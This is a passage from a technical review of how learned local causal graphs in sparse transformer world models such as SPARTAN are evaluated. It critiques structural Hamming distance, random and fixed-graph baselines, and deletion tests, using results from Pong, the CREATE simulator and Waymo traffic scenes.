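### What the theorems leave open for SPARTAN

The theorem by Baumgartner and colleagues identifies the parameters of a system when the state variables and the number of parameters are known. Its proof recovers only the edges from parameters to state variables. The theorem does not guarantee that edges between objects can be recovered, such as an arrow from one ball to another, which a local causal graph of a scene is meant to show.

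The theorems by Hwang and colleagues do cover those edges, but only for a fixed list of fully observed variables and a finite number of regions. Lei and colleagues build on that work but say they make no theoretical claim about identifying local graphs when a scene's composition can vary between samples.

In traffic data, vehicles enter and leave the recorded area, so the same influence can be observed at one moment and hidden the next. A car that has left may still be slowing the cars behind it, which makes it a hidden common cause of their motion, although it was an ordinary token a moment earlier.

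## Comparing a learned graph with the truth

We can read a graph of open gates as a claim about the model, that it used these inputs to make a prediction, or as a claim about the world, that these objects influence what happens next. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a model may use a ball's shadow to predict where the ball will go, so an edge from the shadow describes the model correctly even though the shadow doesn't influence the ball.

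We can test the claim about the model using only the model, by changing an input that has no path to ball A and checking whether the prediction for A stays the same. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate. Testing the claim about the world requires outside knowledge, either a list of the true edges or a record of what happened when someone intervened.

Lei and colleagues, like Pitis and colleagues before them, compare the learned graph with a known one. This tests whether the learned graph is correct about the world, but not whether it shows which tokens the model uses. A thresholded attention graph can match the simulator's graph even if the model also uses tokens whose weights fall below the threshold.

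### Where the true graph comes from

Known causal graphs mostly come from simulations. Andrews and Kummerfeld (2026), in *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery*, attribute this to a lack of real datasets with known causes, and add that simulation designs vary between studies. Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025) criticize the field for still relying on toy datasets and simple metrics.

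Researchers can derive the true graph for each step from a simulator's rules. For Pong, Lei and colleagues count an edge from the ball to each paddle, because the paddles follow the ball. They add an edge from a paddle to the ball when the two collide, and one from the ball to the score when the ball crosses the left or right boundary. In CREATE, a two-dimensional physics simulator with balls, ladders, walls and cannons, they count an edge when objects collide or otherwise interact.

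Even a simple rule leaves some choice about which edges count as true. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (Petri, Asprino and Gangemi, 2025) uses the same game and mentions that the paddles have a maximum speed. When the ball is far above a paddle, the paddle presumably moves up at full speed, and would do the same if the ball were slightly higher or lower. By Pitis and colleagues' definition, which considers only changes near the current state, the ball then has no influence on the paddle. Scoring the learned graph against a list that always includes this edge would count a closed gate as an error.

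Contact logs, in which a simulator records which objects touch, raise similar problems:

- **Time step.** If ball A hits B and B hits C within one step, A's current state affects C's next state although A and C never touch. The log has no entry for that edge. If the simulator checks for contact only at the end of each step, balls that meet and part within the step leave no entry either.
- **What counts as an interaction.** A ball at rest on a plank touches it at every step but collides with it only once. Pitis and colleagues' definition gives an edge at every step, because lowering the plank slightly would let the ball fall.
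- **Constant forces.** A magnet that pulls on a ball from a distance never appears in a contact log, so a learner that discovers the pull gets a spurious edge. Gravity is an edge only if something in the graph represents it. When its strength never changes, it is just part of the rule for how balls move.

Real traffic has no such rules to consult, so Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, asked people which road users mattered to a driver. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of scenes recorded by self-driving cars. Labellers watched 20-second segments in a 3D viewer and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian "whose presence would modify or influence human driver behavior in any way". They were told to include a road user when unsure. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them had marked it.

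By this rule, 13% of road users were causal on average. Their average distance from the recording car was 28 metres, compared with 49 for all road users. All five labellers agreed on most of the causal road users, but 24% had only one vote. In a scene with 50 road users, six or seven would be causal, and requiring a second vote would remove one or two edges from the true graph.

Roelofs and colleagues chose the lenient rule because they wanted to delete everything that was certainly irrelevant. A wrongly included car does little harm for that purpose, but it does more harm in scoring a graph, because a model that correctly ignores the car appears to have missed an edge.

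The labels also differ from a local causal graph in three ways. They cover only influences on the recording car, so they supply one row of the graph. Each label applies to a whole 20-second segment, but each example in the dataset lasts 9.1 seconds, so a cyclist may have mattered only outside the period given to the model. Labellers also did not have to trace chains of influence. If the recording car was behind a queue of five cars, they were expected to mark only the one directly in front, even though braking by the first car could affect the recording car within seconds. Lei and colleagues call the labels subjective and treat them as a qualitative reference, though they also report a distance to them.

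Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, criticise the labels for leaving out these indirect effects, and use paired simulations instead. They simulate a crowd of 8 to 18 pedestrians, remove one, and run the simulation again from the same start. The effect of pedestrian $i$ is the average distance between the two paths of the person whose motion the model must predict:

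$$\mathcal{E}_i=\lVert y-y_{-i}\rVert,$$

where $y$ is the path with everyone present and $y_{-i}$ the path without $i$. In one of their examples, an elderly pedestrian makes a second pedestrian swerve, and a third has to slow down for the second. Removing the elderly pedestrian changes the third one's path, so the simulation detects an influence that a labeller might overlook.

This comes close to the definition of a cause but still requires cut-offs. Rahimi and colleagues call a pedestrian non-causal if their effect is below a small value and causal if it is above a much larger one, which leaves those in between without a category. A causal pedestrian is direct if visible to the affected person at any step, and indirect otherwise. Removing one person at a time can also miss shared causes. In an example from Roelofs and colleagues, two pedestrians block a car's path, and removing either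 one changes nothing because the other still blocks the car.

### Counting wrong edges

The usual measure of disagreement is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges one has to add, remove or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one. For local graphs, we can compute it at every step and take the average.

An average over steps can hide the events that make a local graph worth learning. In an invented game with a ball and two paddles, both paddles follow the ball at every step, so two edges are always present. In 3% of steps the left paddle hits the ball, which adds a third edge, from the left paddle to the ball. The right paddle always misses. The graph has six possible edges, not counting each object's edge to itself.

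A learner can have a nearly perfect mean SHD while missing every collision. If it finds the two constant edges, it makes one error in each of the 3% of steps with a collision, so its mean SHD is 0.03. An empty graph scores 2.03.

Precision and recall for the collision edge show the problem. Precision is the share of reported edges that are real, and recall is the share of real edges that the learner reports. The table compares five learners.

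| Learner | Mean SHD | Precision, collision edge | Recall, collision edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 2.03 | undefined | 0% |
| All six edges, always | 3.97 | 3% | 100% |
| The two constant edges only | 0.03 | undefined | 0% |
| Every collision, plus false alarms in 5% of quiet steps | 0.05 | 38% | 100% |
| Every collision, but one step late | 0.06 | 0% | 0% |

The learner that never detects a collision has the best SHD of the five. The one that detects every collision scores slightly worse, because quiet steps are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are collisions. The late learner scores worst of the last three, since each collision produces a missing edge at one step and a spurious edge at the next. Its precision and recall are also zero, even though it detects each collision one step late. Counting a detection as correct if it falls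 within one step of the collision would distinguish this learner from one that detects nothing.

Precision and recall must be computed separately for the collision edge, or at least for collision steps. Over all edges and steps, the learner with only the constant edges has 100% precision and 98.5% recall. On collision steps alone, its recall is 67%, because it finds two of the three edges. A thousand test steps contain about 30 collisions, so a measured recall of 80% for the collision edge has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

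SHD also can't be compared between worlds of different sizes. A learner that gets 1% of possible edges wrong has an SHD of 0.06 in the three-object game and 2.4 on a table with sixteen balls, where 240 edges between different balls are possible. On that table, an empty graph has an SHD of 2 during a single collision and 0 otherwise, so its SHD is lower than the learner's at every step.

Dividing by the number of possible edges doesn't fix this. The empty graph still gets an error of only 0.8% during the collision, even though it misses every edge. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) also divides the result by the score of a baseline graph that has the right number of edges, all of them wrong. An empty graph then gets 0.5, which no longer looks like a good score. But when the true graph has no edges, as between collisions, the baseline has no edges and therefore no errors, so the ratio is undefined.

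The standard definition counts a reversed edge as one error, whereas *Causal Ensemble Agent* counts it as two. Two seems right for next-state prediction, because the edges from paddle to ball and from ball to paddle are separate and can both be present.

Two studies of the same game may not measure the same thing. Petri and colleagues use six nodes for Pong, including the border and a token for any special rules in force, whereas Lei and colleagues list four objects. When Petri and colleagues rebuilt the sparse transformer, its mean SHD was 11.15, compared with the 1.51 that Lei and colleagues had published. Petri and colleagues suspect that the implementations differ, but they couldn't check because the original code had not been released.

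### What guessing would score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would achieve. Petersen (2024), in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?*, drew 1,000 random graphs with five nodes and seven edges and compared them with a true graph that had eight edges. When edge direction was ignored, the median precision was 0.86 and the median recall was 0.75, close to what established methods achieve on simulated data. The random graphs scored this well because the true graph contains eight of the ten possible connections.

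If $M$ edges are possible, $T$ are true and the guess contains $E$ of them, placed at random, then on average

$$\text{precision}=\frac{T}{M},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{E}{M}.$$

Local graphs are usually sparse, so random guessing has low precision. With sixteen balls and one collision, only 2 of the 240 possible edges are present, so the expected precision is 0.8%. But a random graph with two edges would correctly leave out about 99.2% of the absent edges, so almost any sparse graph scores well on measures that give credit for absent edges.

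Petersen recommends reporting the score of random guessing next to every result, as a negative control. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) does this by generating a random graph with the same number of edges as each learned graph. It then reports how often the random graph does at least as well on SHD. Matching the number of edges matters because some measures improve when a method outputs very sparse or very dense graphs.

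For local graphs, a random graph is too easy a control to beat. In the ball game, a random graph with two edges would have a mean SHD of about 2.7, compared with 0.03 for the learner that never detects a collision. A harder control is the best fixed graph, which in this game is the graph that this learner always outputs. Another is to shuffle the learned graphs across time steps, which preserves how often each edge appears but breaks its link to the state. For the learner with false alarms, shuffling doubles the mean SHD from 0.05 to 0.10 and cuts the recall for collisions from 100% to 8%. Shuffling changes nothing for the learner with only the constant edges, which shows that its graph does not depend on the state.

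### Help from the answer key

Some evaluations use the true graph to tune a method before scoring it. Lei and colleagues chose the threshold for their baseline, an ordinary transformer, by finding the value that gave the lowest SHD, and they note that this is impossible in practice without the true graph. This tuning favors the baseline, so it makes their comparison more conservative. Tuning one's own method this way would overstate how well it works on new data.

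*Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) handles the choice of threshold well by reporting results at both a default of 0.5 and the best threshold in hindsight. The gap between the two shows how much the result depends on using the true graph to choose the threshold. The paper also reports AUC, which needs no threshold but can be misleading when true edges are rare. Suppose a detector on the sixteen-ball table finds 90% of the true edges and wrongly reports 5% of the absent ones. Its AUC is 0.925, but during a single collision it reports on average 1.8 true edges and 11.9 spurious ones, a precision of 13%.

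The object slots may also come from the ground truth. In both simulated worlds, Lei and colleagues give the model a true mask for each object and encode each object separately. Petri and colleagues do the same. The images also show where a moving ball was one step earlier, so that a slot can contain its velocity. These simplifications are reasonable for studying attention, but the resulting SHD is for scenes already divided correctly into objects.

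Without true masks, one slot may contain two objects, and then it is unclear how to score the graph. The SHD can be above zero even when the attention edges contain no error. Suppose one slot in the ball game holds the ball and the left paddle, and a second holds the right paddle. The model can predict every step perfectly with a single edge from the first slot to the second. If we match the first slot to the ball alone, the edge from the ball to the left paddle is missing, and the SHD in a quiet step is 1. If we instead match the slot to both objects and count every influence inside it as present, we recover that edge but add spurious edges from the left paddle to the ball and to the right paddle, so the SHD is 2.

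### Different seeds, different graphs

Training starts from random weights, so repeating it with another seed can give a different graph, as happened with the attention weights that Seitzer and colleagues tested. Lei and colleagues report one SHD for each model and environment, but not how much it varies across seeds.

Ebersberger found that accuracy on unseen mazes varied less between initialisations for the sparse transformer than for the ordinary one, especially with little data. Stable predictions don't guarantee a stable graph, though, because two networks can be equally accurate while attending to different tokens.

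The average SHD can also hide such disagreement. If two runs each have one spurious edge, both have an SHD of 1, but their graphs are identical if the edge is the same and differ by a distance of 2 if it isn't. Comparing the runs directly reveals this difference and requires no true graph, so it is useful for traffic. However, agreement is only weak evidence that a graph is correct. In the example of the gauge and the two magnets, every run may choose the gauge.

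Recent work on causal discovery offers other ways to check a graph when the true one is not available. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, count the inconsistencies between a graph and the data, then shuffle the names of the nodes and count again. A graph that does no better than its shuffled versions is probably wrong. Schkoda, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out*, test a causal model on a pair of variables that they excluded while learning it.

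*Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) tests whether a graph can explain how a rare, extreme event spreads from one variable to others. When an algorithm learned graphs from 50 to 1,600 observations, the paper's tests rejected more of them the further they were from the truth in SHD, but most of the learned graphs scored better than random on a permutation test. The suggested reason is that a graph learned from data naturally fits the dependencies in that data. A sparse world model's graph has the same advantage on the model's training data, so it should at least be tested on other data. These methods also assess one fixed graph, whereas a local graph can change at every step.

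### Deleting objects that should not matter

The deletion test uses an intervention instead of a comparison between graphs. Roelofs and colleagues take a traffic scene, remove every road user that no labeller marked, and run a forecasting model on both the original and the reduced scene. If the removed road users had no influence on the recording car, it would have driven the same way without them. Its recorded path is then still the right answer, and a model that relies only on true causes should predict it as well as before.

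Each forecasting model proposes six possible paths, and the error $e$ is the average distance in metres between the recorded path and the closest of the six. The test score is the average absolute change over $n$ scenes,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|e_i^{\text{reduced}}-e_i^{\text{original}}\big|.$$

The absolute value matters because deletion often improves a prediction by chance. For one model, deletion reduced the error in 43% of scenes, and the average error rose by only 0.019 metres, from 0.376 to 0.395. The average absolute change was 0.141 metres, more than seven times as large.

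Random variation, such as that from SPARTAN's random gates, also adds to the absolute change measured after a deletion, because absolute changes can't be negative and so don't cancel out. Running the model twice on the unchanged scene would show how much of the change comes from this variation.

Lei and colleagues adapted the test to their own environments by removing every object outside the true parent set. They describe this as a special case of an intervention that affects only variables that do not cause the predicted one. They report the average percentage change in error, whereas Roelofs and colleagues divide the average change by the average error, so results from the two studies are not necessarily on the same scale. For example, if two scenes have errors of 0.1 and 1.9 and each changes by 0.1, averaging the percentages gives 53%, while dividing the averages gives 10%.

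The true graph determines what to delete and the prediction error determines the score, so this test doesn't use the learned graph and works even on a dense network. A sparse model can pass with spurious paths in its graph if those paths carry no useful information. It can also fail with a perfect graph, because closed tokens can still affect the prediction through the softmax. To test whether a learned graph describes the model, we would delete the objects that the learned graph lists as irrelevant and measure how much the prediction changes. This doesn't require a true graph. Roelofs and colleagues provide a suitable measure. They draw the paths predicted before and after the deletion on a grid of half-metre squares, then divide the number of squares that both sets cover by the number that either covers.

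The main weakness of the deletion test is that a scene with most of its objects removed may be unlike any scene in the training data. If 13% of 50 road users are causal, the test removes about 43 and leaves an almost empty street. A model may then predict badly because the scene is unfamiliar, even if it had ignored the removed cars in the full scene. Roelofs and colleagues checked how much the number of deletions matters by removing different groups:

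| Removed from the scene | Average absolute change in error (metres, six models) |
|---|---|
| All causal road users | 0.145 |
| All non-causal road users | 0.131 |
| As many non-causal road users as there are causal ones | 0.051 |

Removing all the non-causal road users disturbs the models almost as much as removing all the causal ones. With equal numbers removed, the non-causal road users have only about a third as much effect as the causal ones. The models therefore distinguish between the two groups, and much of the disturbance in the full test comes from removing so many objects at once.

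Roelofs and colleagues also consider explanations other than unfamiliarity. In some reduced scenes, a model predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road, which suggests that it had used other cars to locate the road, even though it also had a map. That would be real reliance on non-causal objects, which the test is meant to detect, but the score alone can't distinguish it from unfamiliarity.

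Training on scenes with missing objects makes such scenes more familiar to the model. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly dropped stationary road users during training, one model's average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Such training makes the model more robust, but it also means a better score need not come from a better graph. Altering an irrelevant object instead of deleting it keeps the number of objects the same. For example, one could give a distant ball the position and velocity it had in another recorded step, much as Pitis and colleagues did to create new training data.

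The assumption that the recorded path remains correct can also fail. Rahimi and colleagues found that removing any one non-causal pedestrian made no difference, but removing more than two together often changed the remaining person's course. Researchers can compute the new path in a simulation and use it as the right answer, but they cannot replay recorded traffic without the other cars.

Finally, deleting only non-causal objects can't reveal edges that are missing or too weak, because a model that ignores every other road user would pass. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also delete causal objects to check that predictions respond, but without knowing how the driver would have reacted, they can't tell whether the response is right. Rahimi and colleagues can, because they simulate the true path both with and without the deleted pedestrian. For each pedestrian, they compare how far the predicted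 path moves after the deletion with how far the true path moves. Across six models, the average error was between 0.02 and 0.05 for non-causal pedestrians and between 0.33 and 0.72 for direct causes, with similar errors for indirect causes. The models mostly underestimated the influence of others, so missing or weak influences were the larger problem in this simulation.

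## What has been recovered in simulated worlds and traffic

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in two simulated worlds and on recorded traffic. They compared its graphs with known ones and its predictions with those of other models, and tested how well each model performed when objects disappeared or the rules changed. SPARTAN clearly beat the dense transformer on most of these tests. Its graph scores in Pong and traffic look less impressive when compared with the scores that very simple graphs would probably get.

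### The test environments

Interventional Pong is a version of the video game in which both paddles follow the ball. Lei and colleagues trained on seven variants. One has the normal rules, and each of the other six changes one rule: the ball curves, the left paddle flees the ball, the right paddle mirrors its usual position, friction slows the ball in the middle of the field, the ball bounces differently off the paddles, or gravity acts on the left half of the field.

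In CREATE, three balls move among a wall, a ladder they can climb, and a cannon that fires them at a fixed speed in the direction it points. All objects start at random positions and angles. The five training variants are the normal rules, no gravity, balls that go down ladders instead of up, a bouncier wall, and a disabled cannon.

The traffic scenes come from the Waymo dataset. Each has roughly 800 map lines, such as lane markings, and 50 vehicles. The model receives up to one second of each vehicle's history and predicts the path of the vehicle in the centre. The scenes are recordings of real roads, so they include no interventions.

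In the two simulated worlds, SPARTAN must learn what each variant changes. It learns one vector, called an intervention token, for each variant. When it trains on the friction variant, for example, it receives that variant's token as an input alongside the object tokens. The model is given the variant's number but no description of the variant. An object is an intervention target at a given step if the path matrix contains a path from the intervention token to that object. In the friction variant, the correct graph has a path from the token to the ball while the ball is in the middle of the field, and no path to the paddles or the score.

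These paths count towards the sparsity penalty like any others, so a token that affected every object would incur a large penalty. Lei and colleagues base this on the hypothesis that natural changes usually alter only a few causal mechanisms. For example, in a country where people drive on the other side of the road, cars still stop at red lights.

The main baseline is an ordinary dense transformer. In the simulated worlds it has three layers, as SPARTAN does. For traffic, the baseline is MTR, an existing forecasting transformer, and the sparse version adds gates to all its attention layers. The sparse version took up to two weeks to train, while the original took less than one week.

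A second baseline learns one fixed graph for the whole dataset. A separate small network predicts each object, and a learned mask, also with a sparsity penalty, selects each network's inputs. This baseline can't handle traffic because the number of vehicles varies between scenes.

### Predictions and graphs

The 2024 preprint gives these results, where lower is better throughout:

| | Pong: error | Pong: SHD | CREATE: error | CREATE: SHD | Traffic: error | Traffic: SHD |
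|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 8.60 | 1.51 | 246.6 | 1.17 | 0.52 | 6.84 |
| Dense transformer | 8.83 | 6.37 | 265.5 | 6.29 | 0.51 | 10.6 |
| Fixed graph | 11.36 | 5.42 | 277.4 | 8.77 | – | – |

In Pong and CREATE, the error is the distance between predicted and actual object vectors. In traffic, it is the average distance between predicted and recorded positions.

The penalty did little harm to the predictions. SPARTAN's error was 3% lower than the dense transformer's in Pong, 7% lower in CREATE and 2% higher in traffic. Lei and colleagues don't report the spread of these figures, so differences this small could be due to chance.

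The graphs differ much more. In both simulated worlds, the dense transformer's graph had more than four times as many wrong edges as SPARTAN's, even though Lei and colleagues had used the true graphs to choose its threshold. Their example sequences show the same pattern. In Pong, SPARTAN's graph shows the ball influencing the paddles at every step, whereas the dense transformer's graph wrongly includes an edge from the score to the ball. In CREATE, SPARTAN's graph gains an edge from a plank to the green ball when the ball bounces off it. The dense transformer's graph contains many interventions that did not happen.

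The fixed-graph model had the largest prediction errors, 32% higher than SPARTAN's in Pong and 12% higher in CREATE. This is some evidence that local graphs suit physical interactions better, but the fixed-graph model also uses separate small networks instead of a transformer, which may explain part of the gap.

### What simple graphs would score

An empty graph misses every true edge, so its SHD is the average number of true edges per step. We can estimate this number for Pong from the game's rules, under which the ball always has an edge to each paddle. If the ball touches a paddle in 5% of steps and crosses a boundary line in 2%, the true graph has about 2.1 edges on average, not counting each object's edge to itself.

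The true graphs may also include edges from the intervention token. In three of the seven variants, the changed rule affects an object at every step. If the friction applies a third of the time, the one-sided gravity half the time, and the changed bounce only on contact, the intervention token adds an average of about 0.55 edges across the seven variants. An empty graph would then score about 2.6.

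The fixed-graph baseline offers a rough check on this estimate. A correct global graph contains every edge that ever occurs, which here means five between objects (ball to both paddles, both paddles to ball, ball to score) and three from the intervention token (to the ball and to each paddle). If about 2.6 of these eight edges are active at a typical step, the rest are spurious at that step, giving the correct global graph an SHD of about 5.4. The baseline scored 5.42. The match may be a coincidence, but the baseline could well have found the correct global graph and scored badly only because most of its edges are inactive at any given step.

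By this estimate, SPARTAN's 1.51 is clearly better than the 2.6 of an empty graph. But a fixed graph with just the two edges from the ball to the paddles would miss only the occasional edges and score about 0.6. A score of 1.51 in Pong therefore doesn't show that SPARTAN recovers collisions or other brief events. The example sequences are better evidence for that, although there are only a few.

The estimate also makes the dense transformer's score puzzling. A threshold higher than every attention weight deletes all edges between different tokens, so a search over all thresholds would find a graph at least as good as the empty one. Yet the best threshold gave 6.37. Perhaps the search did not include such high thresholds, which would make the baseline look worse than necessary. Or the true graphs may contain many more edges than the rules suggest. An empty graph would then score at least 6.37,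 and SPARTAN's result would be much more impressive than it appears here. Lei and colleagues don't report the average number of true edges per step, which would settle this.

CREATE is a better test of local graphs because more of its edges appear and disappear, but an empty graph's score is harder to estimate there because it depends on how often the balls meet something. A ball that hits the wall adds one edge, two colliding balls add two, and a ball on a ladder adds one for every step of its climb. If intervention edges count, the variant without gravity adds three at every step, one for each ball. SPARTAN's 1.17 beats an empty graph only if these edges average more than 1.17 per step.

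For traffic, the human labels allow a more definite estimate. If the true graph has $T$ edges and the learned graph has $E$, of which $H$ are correct, then

$$\text{SHD}=(T-H)+(E-H)=T+E-2H.$$

In the labels by Roelofs and colleagues, 13% of road users influenced the recording car, or about 6.5 in a scene with 50. A graph with no edges would therefore score about 6.5, slightly better than SPARTAN's 6.84.

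SPARTAN's traffic graphs still have some value. With $T=6.5$, the formula gives $E-2H=0.34$, so the labellers marked slightly less than half of the vehicles that SPARTAN picks out. Vehicles picked at random would match only 13% of the time. SHD is a harsh measure here because adding an edge improves the expected score only if the edge is more likely to be right than wrong.

The number of relevant vehicles SPARTAN finds depends on how many it picks. If it picks ten, about 4.8 are correct, which is 74% of the labelled ones. If it picks four, about 1.8 are correct, or 28%. Both cases give an SHD of 6.84. If the dense transformer also picked ten, only about three would be correct.

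Lei and colleagues show one scene in which SPARTAN attends mostly to vehicles moving in the same direction in neighbouring lanes, which largely agrees with the labels. They point out that a distance-based rule would fail because a car far ahead can matter while a nearby one in the opposite lane does not.

### Removing irrelevant objects

The deletion test avoids the problem of scoring edges, because it measures only how much the predictions change when irrelevant objects disappear. The table gives the average percentage change in error, where lower is better:

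| Model | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 24.5 ± 4.4 | 28.6 ± 1.7 | 13.9 ± 0.2 |
| Fixed graph | 22.2 ± 1.3 | 73.6 ± 1.3 | – |
| Nearest-neighbour attention | – | – | 25.5 ± 0.3 |
| Dense transformer | 1,140.2 ± 15 | 138.2 ± 5.6 | 32.8 ± 0.4 |

The dense transformer did worst in all three environments. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so a change of 1,140% means that deletion usually increased the error, on average to about twelve times its original size. But steps with a tiny original error can inflate this average. The test is especially severe in Pong. When the ball is far from both paddles, its only parent is itself, so the test removes three of the four objects. A dense transformer that has always seen four objects may fail simply because the input is unfamiliar.

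In Pong, the fixed graph did slightly better than SPARTAN, but by less than SPARTAN's stated margin. Lei and colleagues explain that the true graph in Pong hardly changes between steps, so one fixed graph is enough. In CREATE, where the graph depends more on the state, the fixed graph's change was more than twice SPARTAN's.

The fixed graph also shows that results from the deletion test and SHD can differ widely. In Pong, its SHD was only about one edge lower than the dense transformer's, but its predictions changed about fifty times less in the deletion test. The small networks had presumably learned to ignore inputs such as a distant paddle, even though the edges from these inputs were always open.

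The traffic result is the strongest evidence that the penalty helps outside a simulator. The nearest-neighbour model, which lets each token attend only to the tokens closest to it, reduced the change from 32.8% to 25.5%. This was about 40% of SPARTAN's reduction, so learning which vehicles matter worked better than relying on distance.

The input to the attention layers also changes less drastically than in Pong. Deleting the irrelevant vehicles removes about 43 of roughly 850 tokens, or 5%, because most tokens are map lines. The street is still unusually empty afterwards, but this is true for all three models.

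Lei and colleagues also compare their 13.9% with results from Roelofs and colleagues, who reported changes of 25% to 38% for other forecasting models and 22% after training on scenes with missing vehicles. The two groups calculate the percentage differently, so the comparison with 22% is only approximate. The dense baseline's 32.8% falls within the range for other models.

### Adapting to changed rules

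The intervention tokens also let SPARTAN adapt to a variant from five trajectories, without being given the variant's number. Gradient descent finds a single intervention token that makes the predictions fit the trajectories, which means fitting only 32 numbers in Pong and 64 in CREATE. This token can differ from all the tokens used in training.

Suppose the five trajectories show a ball that slows down in the middle of the field. The network can already represent this change, so the search only has to find a token close to the one the network learned for friction. If the ball curves and the left paddle moves away from it at the same time, no training token fits, but a vector that combines the effects of two tokens might.

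Lei and colleagues tested both situations. The unseen variants of Pong mostly combine changes from training, such as the curving ball with the fleeing left paddle. In one, the right paddle flees, which only the left paddle did in training. The unseen variants of CREATE change the scene instead. Two have three ladders, and one has two walls and two cannons. The fixed-graph model can't run on these because it needs a fixed number of objects.

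SPARTAN had the lowest error after adaptation in both seen and unseen variants. In seen variants, it often predicted as well as when it was given the variant's number, which is about the best any search for a token could achieve.

It is less clear that the sparse graph explains SPARTAN's advantage. The dense transformer was fine-tuned on the five trajectories, whereas SPARTAN searched for a token. Fine-tuning a whole network on so little data can easily overfit, so much of the advantage may come from the token. The fixed-graph model also searched for a token and did worse than SPARTAN, but its predictions were already worse before adaptation. The comparison lacks a dense transformer that adapts through a token.

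The search also works only for changes that some token can express. Lei and colleagues give the example of a ball that starts to teleport. There may be no token for this behaviour, but fine-tuning would eventually learn it given enough data.

### From "local causation" to "interaction graphs"

The 2024 preprint had the title *SPARTAN: A Sparse Transformer Learning Local Causation*. For the version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Lei and colleagues changed it to *SPARTAN: A Sparse Transformer World Model Attending to What Matters*. They also changed how the abstract describes the model:

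| 2024 abstract | 2025 abstract |
|---|---|
| "learns local causal structures between entities" | "learns context-dependent interaction structures between entities" |
| "sparse local causal models" | "sparse, context-dependent interaction graphs" |
| "accurate local causal graphs" | "local causal graphs that accurately reflects the underlying interactions" |

The later version still uses "causal" for the graphs and the general problem, but no longer in the title or the main description of what the model learns.

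An interaction graph lists which objects help to predict which others in the current situation. A causal graph also describes what would happen if someone intervened. In Pong and CREATE, the training data include interventions and the simulators supply the true edges, so the results are evidence about whether the learned graphs are causal. The traffic recordings contain no interventions, and the labels are human judgements about who mattered to a driver, so it is safer to call what SPARTAN finds there interactions.

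### A second group's results

Petri and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to a state space model, a network that carries a running memory from one frame to the next. A state space layer predicts how each object would move by itself, and an attention layer with gates adds the interactions. They trained the model on seven variants of Pong modelled on those of Lei and colleagues, and tested it on these variants and four combinations of them. For each test, they used 10% of the variant's data to fit an "environment slot", their version of an intervention token, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

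They also built a sparse transformer for comparison and trained both networks with and without the penalty:

| Network | Image error with penalty | Image error without | SHD with penalty | SHD without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State space model | 0.00029 | 0.00035 | 1.41 | 16.40 |
| Transformer | 0.00053 | 0.00053 | 11.15 | 16.81 |

Both networks connected every pair of objects without the penalty. Adding it reduced the state space model's SHD from 16.40 to 1.41 and made its predictions slightly more accurate. This comparison isolates the penalty's effect better than comparing different architectures, because the network is otherwise the same. It also shows that the penalty can work outside a standard transformer.

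The two groups' graphs have different nodes, so the score of 1.41 does not confirm SPARTAN's 1.51, though the two are close. The game's rules are similar, so an empty graph would again score roughly 2 to 3, and a fixed graph with the two paddle edges would score less than 1.

Memory could also change which edges the model needs. A paddle that has been moving up will probably keep moving up, so a network with memory of the last few frames can often predict the paddle's position without attending to the ball. The true graph still has an edge from the ball to the paddle, but the penalty is more likely to remove it, because dropping it adds less prediction error.

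The rebuilt transformer's result is more troubling because the penalty removed only about a third of its errors, and its score of 11.15 is several times worse than the estimated score of an empty graph. Petri and colleagues could not trace the cause without the original code, but their paper describes several differences.

One is the gate. SPARTAN draws each gate at random as 0 or 1, but Petri and colleagues write theirs as

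$$A_{ij}=\sigma(q_i^\top k_j),$$

which is a number between 0 and 1. If their code follows this formula, a gate never closes completely. The network can then lower the penalty without giving up an edge, by shrinking the gate and enlarging the value behind it, just as it can with softmax weights.

Fractional gates also make the path matrix ambiguous. Suppose token 1 reads from token 2 through a gate of 0.4 in each of a model's three layers, and all other gates are near zero. The entry for this pair is then 1.2. Under SPARTAN's rule that an entry of at least 1 is an edge, the pair would count as an edge even though every gate is less than half open. A single gate of 0.9 gives an entry of 0.9, which would not count as an edge. Petri and colleagues do not specify how they turn these fractions into a graph.

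The gate can't be the whole explanation, because their state space model uses the same formula and scored 1.41. The penalty schedule may also matter. Like SPARTAN's, it strengthens the penalty only while the prediction error is below a target. The target is the error of a simpler model without a causal graph, but Petri and colleagues do not give its value. The transformer's error was almost twice the state space model's. If both models had the same target and it lay between their errors, training would have kept pruning the state space model while weakening the penalty on the transformer.

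Even with a target that both networks met, the schedule would change $\lambda$ slowly. Petri and colleagues print the update without a step size, so each update multiplies $\lambda$ by $e^{\mathrm{MSE}-\tau}$. If the error during training is about as small as in the table, $\lambda$ takes about 11,500 updates to fall tenfold when the error is 0.0002 below the target, and about 115,000 when it is 0.00002 below. A network that only just meets the target would hardly be pruned unless training ran for a very long time.

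These explanations are guesses, but the result matters to anyone who wants to use the method, because a group that deliberately followed the original design did not get a sparse graph from a transformer. Baumgartner and colleagues had more success with SPARTAN in 2026, on simulated springs and collisions. However, Lei is a co-author, so the result is not independent, and they scored the recovered masses and spring strengths rather than the edges between objects.

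### Mazes with little training data

Unlike Lei and colleagues, Ebersberger asked whether a sparse world model generalises better. The thesis defines a "sparse-interactive environment" as one in which each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one. Board games are an example, since a move affects only certain pieces. Ebersberger compared the sparse transformer with an ordinary one and with a U-Net, an image-processing network with a built-in bias towards nearby cells.

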